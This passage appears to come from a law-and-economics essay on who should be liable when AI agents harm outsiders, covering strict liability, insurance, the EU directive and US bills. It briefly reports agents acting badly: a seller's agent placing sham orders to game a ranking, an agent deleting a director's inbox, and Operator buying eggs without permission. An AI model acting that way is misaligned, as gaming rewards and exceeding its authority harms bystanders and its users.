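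A rule designer also chooses how much risk to create by deciding whether to offer a reward at all. Suppose that ranking shops by orders is worth $20,000 a year to the marketplace. Under negligence, the marketplace spends $15,000 on the repair and keeps the ranking. Under strict liability, it would also owe the couriers $10,000 for their remaining losses, so it would drop the ranking. That is the right decision if nobody else benefits. But strict liability can also lead a company to drop a reward worth keeping, because the company must pay for harm to others even when it cannot charge for the benefits they receive. If the ranking is worth another $10,000 to new shops, and the marketplace cannot charge them for it, dropping it wastes $5,000 a year.

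### Whom should strict liability fall on?

In the marketplace example, the result depends heavily on which company is liable and how much money the seller has. The table below gives amounts in thousands of dollars a year, assuming the companies do not bargain with each other. The total cost is the couriers' loss plus the cost of prevention.

| Who is strictly liable | What happens | Total cost | Loss left unpaid |
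|---|---|---|---|
| A seller with ample money | The seller restrains its agent | 50 | 0 |
| A seller with only 25 | Nobody acts | 100 | 75 |
| The marketplace | The marketplace repairs its formula | 25 | 0 |
| A seller with only 25, with the marketplace covering any shortfall | The marketplace repairs its formula | 25 | 0 |

In the least-cost comparison, a rich seller that is liable restrains its agent, which makes the total cost twice what is necessary. A liable marketplace makes the cheaper repair instead, and the couriers receive full compensation either way.

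The agent's developer is a third candidate, although the example gives no figure for its precautions. If it had to pay for every sham order, it would raise its prices, as the taxi drivers do, and sellers would use its agent less. It could also bargain with the marketplace more easily than hundreds of sellers could, and would pay $15,000 for the repair to avoid $100,000 in claims. But if it charged every seller the same price, careless sellers would pay no more than careful ones.

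Without a rule like this, competition between developers would not protect the couriers. Shavell shows that market pressure can make restaurants careful if diners know how risky each one is, because diners avoid the dangerous ones. But couriers don't choose the agent, and the sellers who do have little reason to pay extra for one that avoids harming couriers.

### When the liable company has too little money

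The seller with only $25,000 is what Shavell calls "judgment-proof", meaning it cannot pay everything it owes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because that is the most they can lose. They may therefore take too little care, as the seller does, and may also take up risky activities they would avoid if they had to pay in full.

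Shavell also shows that negligence can work better than strict liability when the defendant is fairly poor. Suppose the seller has $40,000 and the marketplace has not repaired its formula. Under negligence, the seller would restrain the agent, because doing so costs $30,000 and frees the seller from all liability, while doing nothing would cost it everything. Under strict liability, it would spend the $30,000 and still owe the couriers $20,000, which is more than it has in total. It would lose everything whether or not it restrained the agent, so it would have no financial reason to do so. A legislature that made small operators strictly liable to protect victims could therefore make those operators less careful.

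The result changes if the marketplace must cover whatever a poor seller cannot pay. If the marketplace does nothing, it pays $75,000. If it spends $15,000 on the repair, the couriers lose only $10,000, which the seller can afford. The marketplace therefore makes the repair, and the couriers are paid in full.

The economists Xinyu Hua and Kathryn Spier analyse a similar arrangement in *Holding Platforms Liable*. In their model, some firms on a platform are safe and others are harmful. If the harmful firms can pay for the damage they cause, making them liable keeps them off the platform, and the platform need not be liable too. If they cannot pay, making the platform liable gives it a reason to charge more for each transaction, which discourages harmful firms, and to spend more on finding and removing them. Even then, the best rule may make the platform pay for only part of the damage the firms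 cannot cover, depending partly on whether the victims are bystanders or the firms' own customers.

The marketplace example differs from Hua and Spier's model because the marketplace wrote the rule that made the harm profitable. If the seller had more than $50,000, it would restrain its agent and pay the couriers itself. The marketplace would then have no shortfall to cover and no reason to repair its formula, and the total cost would return to $50,000. A duty to cover shortfalls is therefore a good remedy when sellers can't pay, but a bad way to get faulty formulas repaired. Direct liability would lead the marketplace to repair its formula however rich the seller is.

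### Would compulsory insurance help?

Another remedy is to require sellers to carry insurance before their agents can trade, because sellers are unlikely to buy enough voluntarily. In Shavell's 1986 example, if a person with $30,000 in assets buys $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise fall on the victim. Many people in that position would sensibly buy less cover or none.

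*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve care if insurers can observe what their customers do, and to weaken it if they cannot. In the marketplace example, ignoring the insurer's own costs and profit, covering the seller would cost $100,000 a year with an unrestrained agent and $20,000 with a restrained one. If the insurer can check for restraint, it will set the premium accordingly, and the seller will spend $30,000 on restraint to save $80,000 in premiums. If the insurer cannot check, the premium is the same either way, so the seller leaves the agent unrestrained and the insurer has to charge the full $100,000.

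Li, writing as an actuary in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, says insurers currently find it hard to price the risk from agents because agents leave thin records and do not behave the same way every time. In one of his examples, an OpenClaw agent deleted the inbox of a director at Meta's AI laboratory, and it was not easy to reconstruct what the agent had done and why. Better records would help insurers as well as courts, and an insurer could refuse to cover agents that don't keep them.

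Some insurers have excluded AI instead. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader "absolute" exclusion for some other business policies. The couriers would gain little if insurers dropped these exclusions, because a standard general liability policy mainly covers bodily injury, property damage and certain advertising and personal injuries. A law requiring sellers to insure their agents would have to specify cover for purely financial losses, or sellers could comply with a policy that paid the couriers nothing.

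Compulsory insurance also burdens honest businesses. Shavell warns that it can keep people with few assets out of worthwhile activities. A small shop with a well-behaved agent but no record to prove it might be unable to afford the premium. Large sellers could more easily pay it, or persuade a regulator that their own assets were sufficient.

### The European directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, and Axios expects it to make it easier to get compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software. A claimant must prove that the product was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can presume a defect in some circumstances, such as when the manufacturer fails to disclose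 relevant evidence.

The directive deals well with the excuse that a developer did not expect its agent's behaviour. Its preamble says that a manufacturer who designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The directive also defines "manufacturer" broadly enough to include a company that develops a product for its own use, so a marketplace that writes its own ranking software could count as one.

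However, the directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used solely for work and data used for professional purposes. The preamble adds that pure economic loss should not by itself trigger liability. The directive would therefore not cover the couriers' wasted time and fuel, or the inflated bills that California's electricity customers paid because of JPMorgan's bidding. Most losses from trading and platform abuse are purely economic. The directive would be more useful against a delivery company whose software rewarded couriers for speeding, if one of them ran someone over.

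Victims of a purely financial loss can still sue under a country's ordinary negligence law, but they face the obstacles that strict liability was supposed to remove.

### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill by U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, went to the Senate Judiciary Committee in September 2025. It would cover purely financial losses, since its definition of harm includes "financial or reputational injury". Bexis (2025), a critic of the bill, identifies four grounds for suing a developer: careless design, careless failure to warn, breach of an express promise about the product, and a defect that makes the product unreasonably dangerous. The last is strict liability, which would apply even if the developer never had a contract with the victim.

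The couriers could argue that an agent is defective if it places sham orders when its user asks only for a better rank. They would have more trouble showing that it is "unreasonably dangerous", a phrase courts developed for products such as cars and power tools. A judge might accept that financial danger is enough, since the bill counts financial injury as harm. The judge might also decide that a program that wastes people's time is not dangerous in the required sense.

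The bill is much more lenient toward the operator, which it calls the deployer. A deployer that substantially modifies the agent or deliberately misuses it is liable as a developer would be. The seller did neither. But if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer may have to pay in its place and then try to recover the money. This is a version of the shortfall rule, but it could make a small shop pay damages owed by a bankrupt AI company. The couriers would gain little if the shop had no money either.

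The bill doesn't mention rule designers, but its definitions may include some of them by accident. An "artificial intelligence system" is any software that can make or facilitate recommendations or decisions using "algorithmic or computational methods (whether dynamic or static)". A formula that ranks shops for customers seems to qualify. A developer is anyone who designs or owns such a system, even for their own commercial use. On that reading, the marketplace would be a developer of its own ranking software, and the couriers could argue that the $15,000 repair was the safer design it should have adopted.

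The marketplace would have a good reply to a claim under the American bill, because both strict liability and a design defect depend on the product's condition "at the time of sale or distribution". The marketplace runs its ranking software itself and has never sold or distributed it. So although the bill covers purely financial losses, which the European directive excludes, it may not cover software that a company makes for its own use, which the directive includes.

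### The CLAIM Act and the model bills

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026, according to Targeted News Service. The draft would make developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care, Stanciuc reports. The Hawley–Murphy bill would instead excuse a developer that took reasonable precautions against hacking.

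Trahan's release describes the draft as a way to hold developers accountable for harms caused by "their agents". That wording would not naturally cover a marketplace with an ordinary ranking formula, unless the marketplace had also built the agent.

A narrower model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for catastrophic harm, without requiring victims to prove a defect. It exempts startups, deployers and end users, and the couriers' losses would be far too small to count as catastrophic. A companion bill on product liability (Future of Life Institute, 2026) would allow claims against developers, distributors and deployers together, and would void contracts that push a leading developer's liability onto other businesses. Both bills bar the defence that an AI system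 acted on its own, much as California's AB 316 does. Neither bill lists the party whose rules the agent exploited among those liable.

### The case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, the law professor who warned that nobody might be liable for an agent's hacking, is one of the main advocates of strict liability for AI developers. *Your AI Breaks It?* compares advanced AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. American courts impose strict liability for such "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and create large risks even when people are careful. Weil thinks those who profit from a risky technology should pay for the damage it does to others.

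The comparison works best for the largest risks. An agent that manages a shop is not like dynamite, and agents are quickly becoming common, which is a problem for Weil's argument under existing law. But Shavell's *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018) argues that courts are wrong to require that an activity be uncommon for strict liability to apply. His earlier work on activity levels helps explain why. If each use of an agent causes some harm that care cannot prevent, the total harm grows with the number of users, and so does the reason to make people consider it.

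Strict liability also spares victims from proving what a careful developer would have done. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that few precedents define how careful AI companies must be. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, uses a February 2025 incident to show that harm can occur without gross carelessness in design. OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without his permission, although OpenAI had built safeguards against that kind of purchase. OpenAI could have pointed to those safeguards in a negligence case, but under strict liability it would have owed the $31.43 anyway.

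But negligence can be easier to prove than it seems. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that courts don't always need to see inside an AI system. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can reasonably infer fault from that alone. A court might similarly infer that something was wrong with an agent that placed and cancelled hundreds of orders. That would be harder to infer if the agent had done something strange only once.

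Weil's proposals also address harm too large for any company to pay for. Suppose a developer worth $1 billion takes a 1% risk of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million, but the developer can expect to pay only $10 million, which is Shavell's judgment-proof problem on a larger scale. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) suggests requiring liability insurance for advanced AI and paying part of any punitive damages into an AI safety fund. According to Harvard College (2026), by February 2026 Weil's framework tied the amount of insurance to a model's dangerous capabilities and used punitive damages for uninsurable risks. A developer would pay these extra damages after a smaller accident that reveals the same danger, while it still has the money.

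Punitive damages would be hard to justify for the couriers' claim. The marketplace can afford the losses from a flawed ranking, so ordinary compensation already gives it enough reason to fix the ranking.

### Innovation and ordinary competition

Opponents of liability without fault worry that companies will withhold useful products if they have to pay for harm they could not reasonably have prevented. The federal policy framework that The Fulcrum describes would not make AI developers responsible when third parties misuse their tools, and it recommends that Congress avoid open-ended liability that could produce excessive lawsuits.

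The objection that strict liability could drive useful agents off the market is weaker when an agent's users gain more than its victims lose. Suppose an agent is worth $20 million a year to its users, earns its developer $3 million and does $5 million of damage to other people. If the developer were strictly liable, it would lose $2 million a year at its current price, but it could raise the price to cover the damage and users would still benefit. If users would rather give up the agent than pay for its harm, the agent was probably not worth having. The objection is stronger when the benefits go to people who don't pay for the agent, or when nobody can estimate the damage well enough to set a price.

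Haykel considers a compromise that gives companies immunity if they take precautions such as outside audits and public disclosure. That would make their costs more predictable and might reveal dangers before anyone is hurt. But the couriers would lose their claim against any company that had earned immunity, and an audit of an agent might not cover the marketplace's formula.

Strict liability is harder to justify for purely financial losses, because honest competition causes them all the time. If a seller's agent finds a cheaper supplier and wins customers from a rival, the rival loses money, but nobody thinks the seller should pay. Making operators strictly liable for every financial loss their agents cause would penalise improvements that markets are meant to reward. Lawmakers therefore need a way to separate harmful exploitation from competition. The AI LEAD Act relies on a defect in the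 product to do this. A law aimed at rule designers could instead cover losses to outsiders from conduct that defeats the purpose of a reward, such as placing orders that nobody meant to keep. Judges would then have to decide what the reward was for, which is simple for a ranking based on orders but harder for a complicated payment formula.

### Could victims become careless?

People who know they will receive compensation have less reason to protect themselves. The couriers have no precautions to take, but other victims do. If the two Oslo traders had been strictly liable for Timber Hill's losses, the brokerage would have had little reason to fix its trading robot. Most strict liability systems therefore reduce or refuse compensation when the victim was careless.

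That defence encourages victims to take care, but it doesn't limit how often they take the risk. In Shavell's example, if drivers pay for every accident in which the pedestrian was careful, pedestrians will cross the road carefully but walk more than they would if they bore the risk. Under negligence, careful drivers drive too much. Shavell proves that no rule based only on the parties' care and the amount of harm can solve both problems, because that would require drivers and pedestrians each to bear the whole loss. Strict liability is therefore better when limiting the injurer's activity matters more than limiting the victim's. That favours the couriers, who are only responding to what look like real orders.

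A no-fault fund, which Haykel also discusses, would pay victims quickly without deciding who was responsible. If a marketplace with a million orders a year charged ten cents on each, it would raise $100,000, enough to cover the couriers' whole loss. But if customers paid the charge, neither the marketplace nor the seller would have a reason to prevent the sham orders, and the loss would recur every year. Charging more for shops with many cancellations would give sellers a reason to restrain their agents, though it would leave the formula unchanged.

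Compensation can also be exploited. If a fund or marketplace automatically paid couriers for every cancelled trip, a dishonest courier could have an agent place and cancel orders, then collect the payments. The scheme's designer would need to check that the courier had travelled and had no connection with the buyer.
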